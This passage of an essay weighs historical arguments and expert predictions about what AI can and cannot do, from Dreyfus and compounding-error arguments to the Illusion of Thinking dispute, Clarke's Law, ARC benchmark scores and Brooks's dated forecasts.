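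Few logicians accept the argument today, though its conclusion could still be true for some other reason. The argument would hardly matter for forecasting, because it gives no reason to think any particular practical task will stay out of reach. Even if step 3 were sound, a machine could still beat every mathematician on every problem people actually pose.

### Dreyfus on programs that follow rules

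The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI without relying on a theorem, first in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and then at greater length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He criticized programs that manipulated symbols by rules a programmer had written. One of these, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Dreyfus thought the field kept repeating a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

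*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) lists what Dreyfus thought a machine would need to recognise patterns as people do. It would have to tell the essential features of a case from the inessential, use cues at the edge of awareness, take account of context, and see an individual as typical of its kind. A programmer writing rules has to decide beforehand which features matter, but the features that matter depend on the situation. A rule for choosing between rules would have the same problem. Dreyfus concluded that rule-following programs would do well on small, closed problems and stall on open ones.

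He was largely right about the AI of his day and the generation that followed. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the expert systems of the 1980s, for which specialists wrote out their knowledge as rules. The systems often failed in new situations because the rules left out common sense that the specialists used without knowing it. The computer scientist Hector Levesque gave an example of such knowledge in 1988 when he asked whether a crocodile could run the steeplechase. Most people know the answer at once, though they have never seen or read it.

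Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He thought chess and go were too complex for the computers of his time and would need a different type of machine. But IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, was the kind of program he was attacking, running on much faster hardware. It mostly searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with hand-tuned rules. Computers took until 2016 to beat one of the world's best go players, and the program that did it relied on learned networks.

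Most of Dreyfus's argument doesn't apply to learned networks, because nobody has to write down which features matter. He had allowed for something like them, quoting Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition would need a new type of computer whose individual components did not carry out "simple, easily described functions". That fairly describes the weights in a neural network. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart defended the networks of the time against researchers who programmed explicit rules. Neither Dreyfus nor Shannon seems to have expected the new type of computer to be a program running on the old type. Dreyfus had objected that even if people knew the equations of the brain, solving them for its simplest reaction would take prohibitively long, but networks don't need those equations.

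Mitchell wrote in 2021 that learned networks had a similar weakness, because they often pick up statistical shortcuts that give the right answer for the wrong reason. She thought AI still lacked common sense. Large language models now answer the crocodile question easily, but there is no agreed test of whether they understand the answer as a person does. Dreyfus thought that understanding depended on having a body and living a human life.

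His warning against over-optimism has lasted better. He used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating every improvement in a program as progress towards human-level AI. His brother compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison gives a good reason not to infer success from a first step, but no reason to think success is impossible.

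### Errors that compound

Around 2023 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models must go wrong over long texts. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. If each token is wrong with probability *e*, and one error ruins the text, a text of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 0.00004. The calculation is correct, and better models only postpone the problem, because at any fixed error rate above zero, the probability approaches zero as the text grows.

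The argument from accumulating errors depends mostly on the premise that errors are never repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that later tokens never bring a wrong text closer to the right one. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) likewise treats an early error as irreversible. A model can't erase a token it has written, but it can write "that was a mistake" and redo the calculation. If only the final answer counts, the mistake then does no harm. Without revision, the same argument would show that a human author who got one word in a hundred wrong could never finish a book.

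The following figures show how much repair matters when one step in a hundred goes wrong and the task has 1,000 steps.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00004 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 |

The premise that every token is equally likely to be wrong is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate on a few key tokens, where the text could go in several directions, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens have a 1% chance of error and the others have a chance of one in 100,000, the whole text is correct about 81% of the time. But the number of key tokens probably grows with the length of the task, so accuracy would still decline, though more slowly.

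So the dispute depends on how many errors a model repairs, and the measurements are mixed. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors did accumulate with length in the text generators of the time, and suggested this as one reason why GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell into repetition. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) looked at the last digit of a long arithmetic answer, which doesn't depend on the digits in the middle. Models got it right more often when the digits before it were right, so early errors did spread. But the result also means that the models' internal state differed after right and wrong digits, and developers might be able to use that difference to catch mistakes.

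More recent evidence on self-correction is discouraging. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined the written reasoning of freely downloadable models as they solved image CAPTCHAs. In 68% of attempts, the model misread the puzzle within the first two steps, and it mostly defended the misreading afterwards. Made-up observations appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of the written reasoning and 85% of the longest quarter. Length may not be the cause, since harder puzzles may produce both longer reasoning and more errors. Still, these models fell far short of repairing 99% of their mistakes.

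A model's mistakes can be corrected from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The researchers had fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, propose each move, giving each copy the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, and accepted a move only when it had three more votes than any other. The system made every move correctly.

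In their formula, if each vote is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to the same rival, the right move wins by *k* votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). Suppose one vote in a hundred is wrong. Without voting, the chance of making about 1.05 million correct moves in a row is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to about 34%, and a lead of four to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead.

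This refutes the claim that a system built from text-predicting models must fail at long tasks, but the task was unusually well suited to voting. The researchers supplied the strategy, so every step had one right answer. Voting also helps only if the copies don't all make the same mistake. In two test runs on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both, but in the full run one step took 18 rounds of voting. Someone writing a novel or planning a company has no such strategy to supply, and often no way to tell whether two answers agree.

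### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Meyerson and colleagues chose the Tower of Hanoi because of a dispute that had begun a few months earlier. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models, which are large language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers chose puzzles because they could make them harder by adding disks or pieces while keeping the rules the same. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and the researchers usually took 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

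Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on larger ones. Near that point the reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

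Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a paper written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. He raised three objections:

- At about ten tokens a move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't print the solution for more than 12 disks.
- The Apple team had tested a river-crossing puzzle with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which has no solution, and had scored the models as failing.
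- When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones. He ran too few trials for a firm figure.

The revised Apple paper drops the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. But Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and Lawsen concedes that the models failed before reaching it. Shojaee and colleagues also reject letting the models use programs, because they were testing whether the models could reason, not whether they could get the answer.

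A replication partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removed the length problem, but the model still had trouble at about eight disks. When they used only solvable river crossings, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

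LeCun's formula may explain much of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks, or 255 moves, in 18.2% of attempts. If every move carried the same independent risk of error, that risk would be about 0.67%. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success, which would be about 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, though the model's accuracy on each move would be unchanged. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by shuffling the disks' labels, so that models couldn't rely on a memorised solution, and giving them an explicit method. The failures were consistent with small random errors adding up.

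Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out random slips by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, and its accuracy still collapsed. But a model that does this will still make a mistake whenever the most likely token is wrong. Their better evidence is where the failures occurred. With eight disks, the first error typically came at about move 40. A constant 0.67% risk of error per move would put it at about move 90 on average in the failed attempts, and it wouldn't make a model fail sooner with twelve disks than with ten. So constant random slips probably weren't the only cause.

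Later work with stronger models has not settled the question. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They again reported abrupt drops beyond some level of difficulty. They reasoned that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually, while one that relies on surface patterns should collapse. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the chance of getting each move right raised to the number of moves, predicts a sharp collapse for any solver that makes occasional mistakes, so an abrupt drop doesn't show whether a model is reasoning. Occasional mistakes alone do not as easily explain their finding that gains on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others.

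### Sorting the arguments

| Argument | What the proof or evidence covers | Where the conclusion goes further | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | Every program | Nowhere | Correct impossibility claim |
| Minsky and Papert's theorem | Single-layer networks | Nowhere | Correct impossibility claim |
| Minsky and Papert's guess | Nothing proved | Networks with many layers | Wrong, but they admitted the possibility |
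| Lucas and Penrose | Consistent systems with fixed rules | Every machine | Still open; the argument fails |
| Dreyfus on chess | The slow programs of the 1960s | Faster programs of the same kind | Nerve |
| Dreyfus on recognition and translation | Programs built from written rules | Digital computers in general | Imagination (missing method), if he meant all digital computers |
| Compounding errors | Errors that nothing repairs | Systems that check their work | Nerve, if the claim covers such systems |
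| *The Illusion of Thinking* | Single attempts by 2025 models, without tools | Possible "fundamental barriers" | Too vague to score |

Under the knowledge test, it was clearly a failure of nerve to say in 2023 that compounding errors meant text-predicting models could never be part of a reliable long process. John von Neumann had explained by 1956 how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by taking majority votes, and engineers had long used error correction in communications and computer memory. Nobody had published how well the models would correct themselves unaided, however, so a coder should not count doubt about that as a failure of nerve.

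The mistake also resembles Campbell's calculation about the Moon rocket. Both men used correct formulas in which one quantity is an exponent, so a modest change in an assumption changes the answer enormously. Engineers found designs that the two calculations had left out, in which a rocket drops its empty tanks during the climb and an AI system discards its wrong answers during the task.

The dubious step in Lucas's argument is a claim about what people can know, not a numerical error like Campbell's. Dreyfus's mistake is closer to that of Newcomb, who applied a true law about one design of flying machine to every design. Apple's researchers made a different kind of mistake when they scored models on river-crossing puzzles without using an existing proof that the larger puzzles had no solution.

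Readers could have spotted most of these gaps at the time by comparing the machines that the proof or evidence covered with the machines in the conclusion. But finding a gap doesn't show that anyone will fill it. Minsky and Papert pointed out the gap in their own argument in 1969, and researchers took well over a decade to train networks with many layers successfully.

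## What eminent people said AI would and would not do

Lucas and Dreyfus set out their reasoning step by step, but most famous statements about AI are a sentence or two from a book, a talk or an interview, and people repeat them because of who said them. Clarke's Law concerns statements like these.

This section covers twelve dated statements, in the speakers' own words, about what machines will or won't do. Each speaker already had high standing in computing, AI or a neighbouring field, and events could at least partly settle each claim. The statements were chosen to include promises, denials that have held up so far, and claims that nobody can settle yet. The list is useful for checking whether Clarke's classes fit the mistakes, but not for estimating how often eminent people are wrong, because these statements are still famous and people remember striking failures best.

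### Promises from Simon, Minsky and Hinton

Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, helped write the Logic Theorist. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. The 30% margin that Fye and colleagues used would have allowed an error of three years on a ten-year forecast.

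Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. Machines could not do so in 1985 and still can't. Computers now write a great deal of software, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that he knows of no robot that reliably helps old people get into bed, wash or use the toilet, which home aides do routinely.

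Marvin Minsky wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation." If a generation is thirty years, he was wrong. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him making an even bolder forecast, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. The two forecasts are often cited together, but Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, so the second forecast fails the second condition and is not among the twelve.

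Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize in physics, told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

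Hinton was partly right about reading scans. A Swedish trial with about 80,000 women found in 2023 that AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% without reducing the number of cancers detected. But radiologists also choose which scan to order, compare it with the patient's history, talk to other doctors and perform some procedures. The profession is short of people. The Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

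Clarke's two categories don't cover these errors. Simon and Minsky had watched programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, and they assumed the rest of intelligence would follow at the same pace. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. Hinton's mistake was mainly about what a radiologist's job involves, and less about what the software could do.

### Lighthill and Hofstadter

The British government's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and published his report in 1973. He thought the field had failed to deliver what its founders had promised, and he blamed the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 10²⁰ after twenty. Methods that worked on small puzzles therefore failed on real problems, unless people supplied a lot of knowledge about the subject. Lighthill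 was right about the methods of the time, and expert systems, which relied on such knowledge, later had problems too.

In a televised debate that year he also called the general-purpose robot "a mirage". He gave no date and no proof. Nobody has built such a robot in the 53 years since, so his claim has held, but a working one would refute it.

In his Pulitzer Prize-winning book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered that programs might one day do so, but "they will not be exclusively chess programs" (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). They would have general intelligence, and might say they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

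This was a claim about a specific method, and Deep Blue refuted it. It was also a failure of nerve, because Claude Shannon had explained in 1950 how a computer could play chess by searching ahead and scoring positions, and by 1979 programs of that kind were beating strong amateurs. The programs mainly lacked speed. Davis, a computer scientist, recalls that the prediction seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he adds that he may be misremembering in his own favor.

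Like Hofstadter, the Scottish chess master David Levy doubted chess programs, but he put a time limit on his prediction. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, although the program took a game off him. He lost to a better program in 1989, but by then the ten years had passed.

Hofstadter has since changed his mind about AI in general. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes him saying in 2023 that its progress had "caught me off guard" and felt like an oncoming tsunami. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, people widely cited his criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3, while in private he had been voicing the opposite worry since at least 2014. His published remarks alone therefore made him seem a more confident sceptic than he was.

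### LeCun on the table and Chomsky on John

In a January 2022 podcast interview, Yann LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which everyone knows will move if the table is pushed. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine that learned only from text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never going to learn about this".

The argument assumes that the information isn't in any text and that a model learns only what some text states outright. Both assumptions are doubtful. Physics textbooks discuss how friction carries a load along with the surface under it, and novels describe trays, carts and ships moving with things on them. Predicting text well also often requires combining facts from many places. ChatGPT, which then worked only with text, could answer the question within about a year.

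A model could have learned the answer to that question from transcripts of the interview, which are on the internet, where developers collect their training text. Variations are therefore a better test. Today's models also easily predict what happens to a cup on a tray on a trolley when somebody pushes the trolley, or to a plate when somebody whips the tablecloth from under it. LeCun's "never" was a failure of nerve, because OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020 and the main change needed was more of the same training.

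LeCun's broader view is that text holds only a tiny part of what there is to know about the world, which is still an open question. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", which learn from video and sensors to predict the consequences of actions. In March 2026 The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reported that he granted language models were becoming really good at writing code, but said they were "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". In June, Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reported him saying that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way".

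LeCun's "not at all" is a claim that a named method cannot reach human level, and a language model that did so would refute it. His "slow" is a claim about timing with no date attached, so hardly anything would refute it. He may have been speaking loosely on one of the two occasions. He also has a stake in the answer, since investors have put $1.03 billion into his alternative. That doesn't make him wrong, and the people who say that language models will reach human level have investors too.

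The linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, argued in "The False Promise of ChatGPT" (New York Times, March 2023) that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain. Their test sentence was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which people understand to mean that nobody can reason with John. They wrote that the programs "may well" take it to mean that John refuses to talk to others. Current models read the sentence correctly and can describe the grammar that separates the two meanings. But the forecast is too vague to score, because "may well" allows for either result.

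Chomsky has made a sharper claim elsewhere, that these programs would learn a language impossible for humans as easily as a real one and so can reveal nothing about human language. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small models on English and on altered versions of it, such as one with shuffled words and one with a rule that marked verbs by counting words. The models had more trouble with the impossible versions than with English. This counts against Chomsky's claim as he stated it, though it doesn't show that a model learns language as a child does.

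### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 as a kind of intelligence test for machines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. No puzzle repeats another, and the rules use only ideas a small child has, such as counting, symmetry and what makes something an object.

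The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet in June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, when Chollet was helping to launch a million-dollar prize for solving the test. Chollet said ordinary people scored about 85%, while GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, got about 5%. He described a large language model as a "big interpolative memory" that stores many patterns of reasoning and retrieves the one that fits. This works on school mathematics but fails when a puzzle calls for a new pattern. In his view, making the model bigger adds patterns, which makes it more useful but not more intelligent.

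Patel asked whether the biggest model a year later might reach 80%. Chollet was "pretty skeptical", but added, "I'm not saying it's not going to happen." He said a high score could still come from memory if developers trained a model on millions of similar puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder second version in 2025 and a third in March 2026. In the third, the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and goal of small games by exploring them. People can solve all of the games.

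| When | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | GPT-4o, asked directly | 1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, before release | 1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5, a very large model without long reasoning | 1 | about 10% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2 | 54% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 98% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.5% |
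| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 3 | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own memory features | 3 | 99.9% |

The last two rows are from the same day but used different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model, sends back its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still consult. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports 62.7% with the harness the Foundation uses to compare all developers' models. The 99.9% comes from a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, while the Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The lower figure is the better measure of what the model can do on equal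 terms, while the higher one may be a fair guide to what a customer could build with it.

Chollet's forecast had six months to run when o3 passed 80%. Whether he was wrong depends on how o3 got its score and whether it counts as "an LLM" in his sense. OpenAI had trained that version partly on ARC's public puzzles, and it used thousands of dollars of computing on each puzzle to get 87.5%. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 53% at a medium setting. OpenAI had also trained o3 to work through problems at length before answering, unlike a plain LLM such as GPT-4.5, which stayed near 10% despite its size. He was therefore right that scale alone would not be enough. Chollet himself didn't use any of this as an excuse. When the o3 result came out, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

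In the June 2024 interview, Chollet had already named two of the methods that raised the scores. One was program search, in which a computer generates many candidate rules and tests them on the examples. The other was fine-tuning at test time, which means briefly retraining the model on each new puzzle. Jack Cole had used it to get 35% from a model with 240 million adjustable weights, tiny by the standards of the time. Chollet said such a model got 1 or 2% without the retraining.

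Less than a week later Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, reported a score of 50% on a public set of the puzzles using GPT-4o, an existing model. He had it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method combined an LLM with the search that Chollet had been recommending.

The method behind o3 is a harder case. Researchers had published its parts by 2022, showing that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, that a model can learn from its own successful reasoning, and that taking the most common of many answers helps. Patel told Chollet that believers in scale expected to add this kind of deliberate reasoning to larger models and thought it would be fairly easy. Chollet replied that it was not a technical detail: "It is everything." He agreed with them about what was missing but thought it would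 be harder to supply. Nobody outside the companies could have looked up the answer, because OpenAI did not release its first model of this type until September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe only in January 2025.

The ingredients had been published, but evidence that they would work so well together had not. Chollet made a hedged claim about timing that erred, if at all, by expecting progress to take longer than it did. If he had said that no system built on a language model could ever solve ARC, that would have been a failure of nerve, since Greenblatt was halfway there within days. Chollet also said that a "critical mass" of cases where a model adapts to something truly new would change his mind. He didn't say how many cases that would take, so people will disagree about whether the third version of his test supplies enough.

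### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, whose robots vacuum millions of homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He marked each one "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime".

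Most of Brooks's dates were later than those the companies promised. In *House Cleaning*, his latest review from mid-2026, he scored seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before their dates arrived. That left 19 predictions, five of them marked "not in my lifetime".

| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | State by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo, the market leader, planned ten cities by the end of the year |
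| Driverless taxis to any address within part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Running, with remote human help |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that helps old people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No repeatable demonstration of even one |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
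| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Both companies had paused their flights |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up pretty well and that overall he was "a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" can be optimistic without being wrong, because it fails only if the event happens before then. If the event never happens, the forecast is correct. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them "not wrong". His "by" dates are riskier and have done worse. The regular space tourism he expected by 2026 isn't coming, and he thinks his forecast that a major city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031 is in grave danger of being wrong.

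The driverless taxi to any address is the most awkward item for Brooks. By the ordinary meaning of the words, Waymo has run this service for years, so he was too pessimistic by most of a decade. Brooks objects that the companies promised cars that drive themselves, and Waymo's cars rely on people. When a car can't handle a dead traffic light, remote staff tell it to ignore the light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark signals that some of them blocked junctions. The service does differ from what the companies promised. But his 2018 wording says only "driverless", and a scorer who lets forecasters tighten their definitions afterwards will find few errors. To his credit, he applied the looser definition to the 50 cities, where it works against him.

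In his best-known success, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would win general acceptance between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the key paper. Large language models won that acceptance in 2023, and their key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, dates from June 2017. Brooks says he had no idea that it would be language models. His forecast allowed for something he couldn't name, which is close to what Clarke asked of forecasters. But large language models are a form of deep learning, which means learning with many-layered neural networks, so a strict scorer would say that deep learning itself was the next big thing.

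Brooks also failed to make any prediction about the Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He nearly forecast when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but sensibly left it out because he knew nothing about pricing it.

### Knuth's change of opinion

Donald Knuth, the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, sounded sceptical of ChatGPT in April 2023, when he was 85. He published its answers to twenty questions he had set it and pointed out its mistakes. He closed by saying that he would leave such research to others and spend his own time on things that were "authentic and trustworthy".

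Three years later Knuth (2026), in *Claude's Cycles*, opened with "Shock! Shock!" and admitted he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem concerns a cube of *m* × *m* × *m* points. Three one-way arrows leave each point, one along each dimension, and lead to the next point in that direction. An arrow that leaves one face of the cube comes back in at the opposite face. Knuth wanted a general rule, for every *m* above 2, for dividing all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once. When *m* = 3, for example, the 81 arrows make three tours of 27 steps.

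Knuth's friend Filip Stappers, who had already found answers by computer for *m* from 4 to 16, gave Claude the problem in Knuth's own words. Claude wrote programs to test one approach after another, and on its 31st attempt, about an hour in, it found a rule that worked for the odd values it tried. Stappers checked it for every odd number up to 101. Knuth then proved that the rule always works, and showed that it was one of exactly 760 rules of the same general kind.

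Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and keep reminding it to write down its progress. On even values of *m*, it got stuck and eventually couldn't run its own programs properly. Others solved the even case within days using newer OpenAI models, one of which wrote a 14-page proof for even *m* from 8 upwards that Knuth called apparently flawless.

But in 2023 Knuth had only reported some errors and decided how to spend his time. He hadn't predicted that machines would never do this, so the 2026 note didn't refute him, and he isn't among the twelve.

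### Both halves of Clarke's Law

| Speaker | Age | Claim | Type | Outcome by late 2026 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, with Newell, 1958 | 41 | A computer will be chess champion within ten years | Timing | Happened in 1997 | Right answer, wrong date |
| Simon, 1965 | 48 or 49 | Machines able to do any human work within twenty years | Timing | Not yet | Over-optimism |
| Minsky, 1967 | 39 or 40 | AI substantially solved within a generation | Timing | Not by 1997, disputed now | Over-optimism |
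| Lighthill, 1973 | 49 | The general-purpose robot is a mirage | Impossibility | Nobody has built one | Still open |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | 34 | No program that plays only chess will beat everyone | Impossibility, by one method | Refuted in 1997 | Nerve |
| Hinton, 2016 | 68 | Networks better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Timing | True of some tasks, not the job | Over-optimism |
| Brooks, 2018 | 63 | No driverless taxis in 50 big US cities before 2028 | Timing | Far fewer cities | Right so far |
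| Brooks, 2018 | 63 | No driverless taxis to any address before 2032 | Timing | Running, with remote help | Right answer, wrong date (disputed) |
| LeCun, 2022 | 61 | Text alone will never teach that objects move with a table | Impossibility, by one method | Refuted within about a year | Nerve |
| Chomsky, 2023 | 94 | Programs "may well" misread a sentence about John | Hedged | Current models read it correctly | Too vague to score |
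| Chollet, 2024 | 34 | An LLM is unlikely to reach 80% on ARC within a year | Timing, hedged | o3 got 87.5% in six months | Right answer, wrong date, if o3 counts |
| LeCun, 2026 | 65 | LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence | Impossibility, by one method | Unknown | Still open |

None of the twelve forecasts is a clear failure of imagination. The two that wrongly called something impossible are failures of nerve, and most of the other errors are about dates, which Clarke deliberately left out.

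A quick count of the table supports Clarke's Law, but it would do so whoever the speakers were. Events have settled two of the four impossibility claims, and both were wrong. Simon was right that a computer could become chess champion, and nobody has shown that the other promises are impossible. When claims are scored without dates, events can show that something is possible, but only a proof can show that it is impossible. Every denial that events settle is therefore wrong, and every promise they settle is right.

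Forecasts lose this advantage when they are judged by their dates. If "possible" means "possible by the date I gave", then all four forecasts by Simon, Minsky and Hinton were wrong, though Hinton's ten years have a few weeks left. The fairest method is to score the possibility and the date separately, so that Simon gets credit for chess but his date is recorded as 29 years too early. The date often matters more to the people listening, since a chess federation in 1958, for example, could have ignored computers for decades without harm.

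The table gives little evidence about the effect of age. Hofstadter, at 34, made the same kind of mistake that LeCun made at 61. Except for Hinton's, the most hopeful forecasts came from men in their forties or younger. Clarke joked that physicists are old after thirty, and by that standard all of the speakers were old.

Clarke's Law applies clearly to LeCun, who is 66 and a highly distinguished computer scientist. He told the VivaTech conference, Observer reports, that world models might take machines "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", and by Clarke's Law he is almost certainly right. He also says that language models won't get there, and by the same law he is very probably wrong. Both routes would then work, but an investor choosing between them would still not know which will arrive first. LeCun did make one prediction with a date, saying in June 2026 that there would be no "country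 of geniuses in a data center" in 2027. People can check this at the end of 2027 if they agree by then on what would count as a country of geniuses.

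## AI forecasts from expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and tournaments keep correct forecasts as well as mistaken ones, so the record doesn't depend on which statements people happen to remember. The organisers write the questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and everyone gets the same questions. The forecasts are numbers, so anyone can later measure the size of a mistake.

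In a survey, the organisers send questions to a large group, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and combine the replies. Respondents usually gain nothing by being right. In a tournament, forecasters give probabilities, can often revise them, and win money or standing under a scoring rule. One common rule, the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10% to seem hard-headed, her expected penalty rises to 0.25, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

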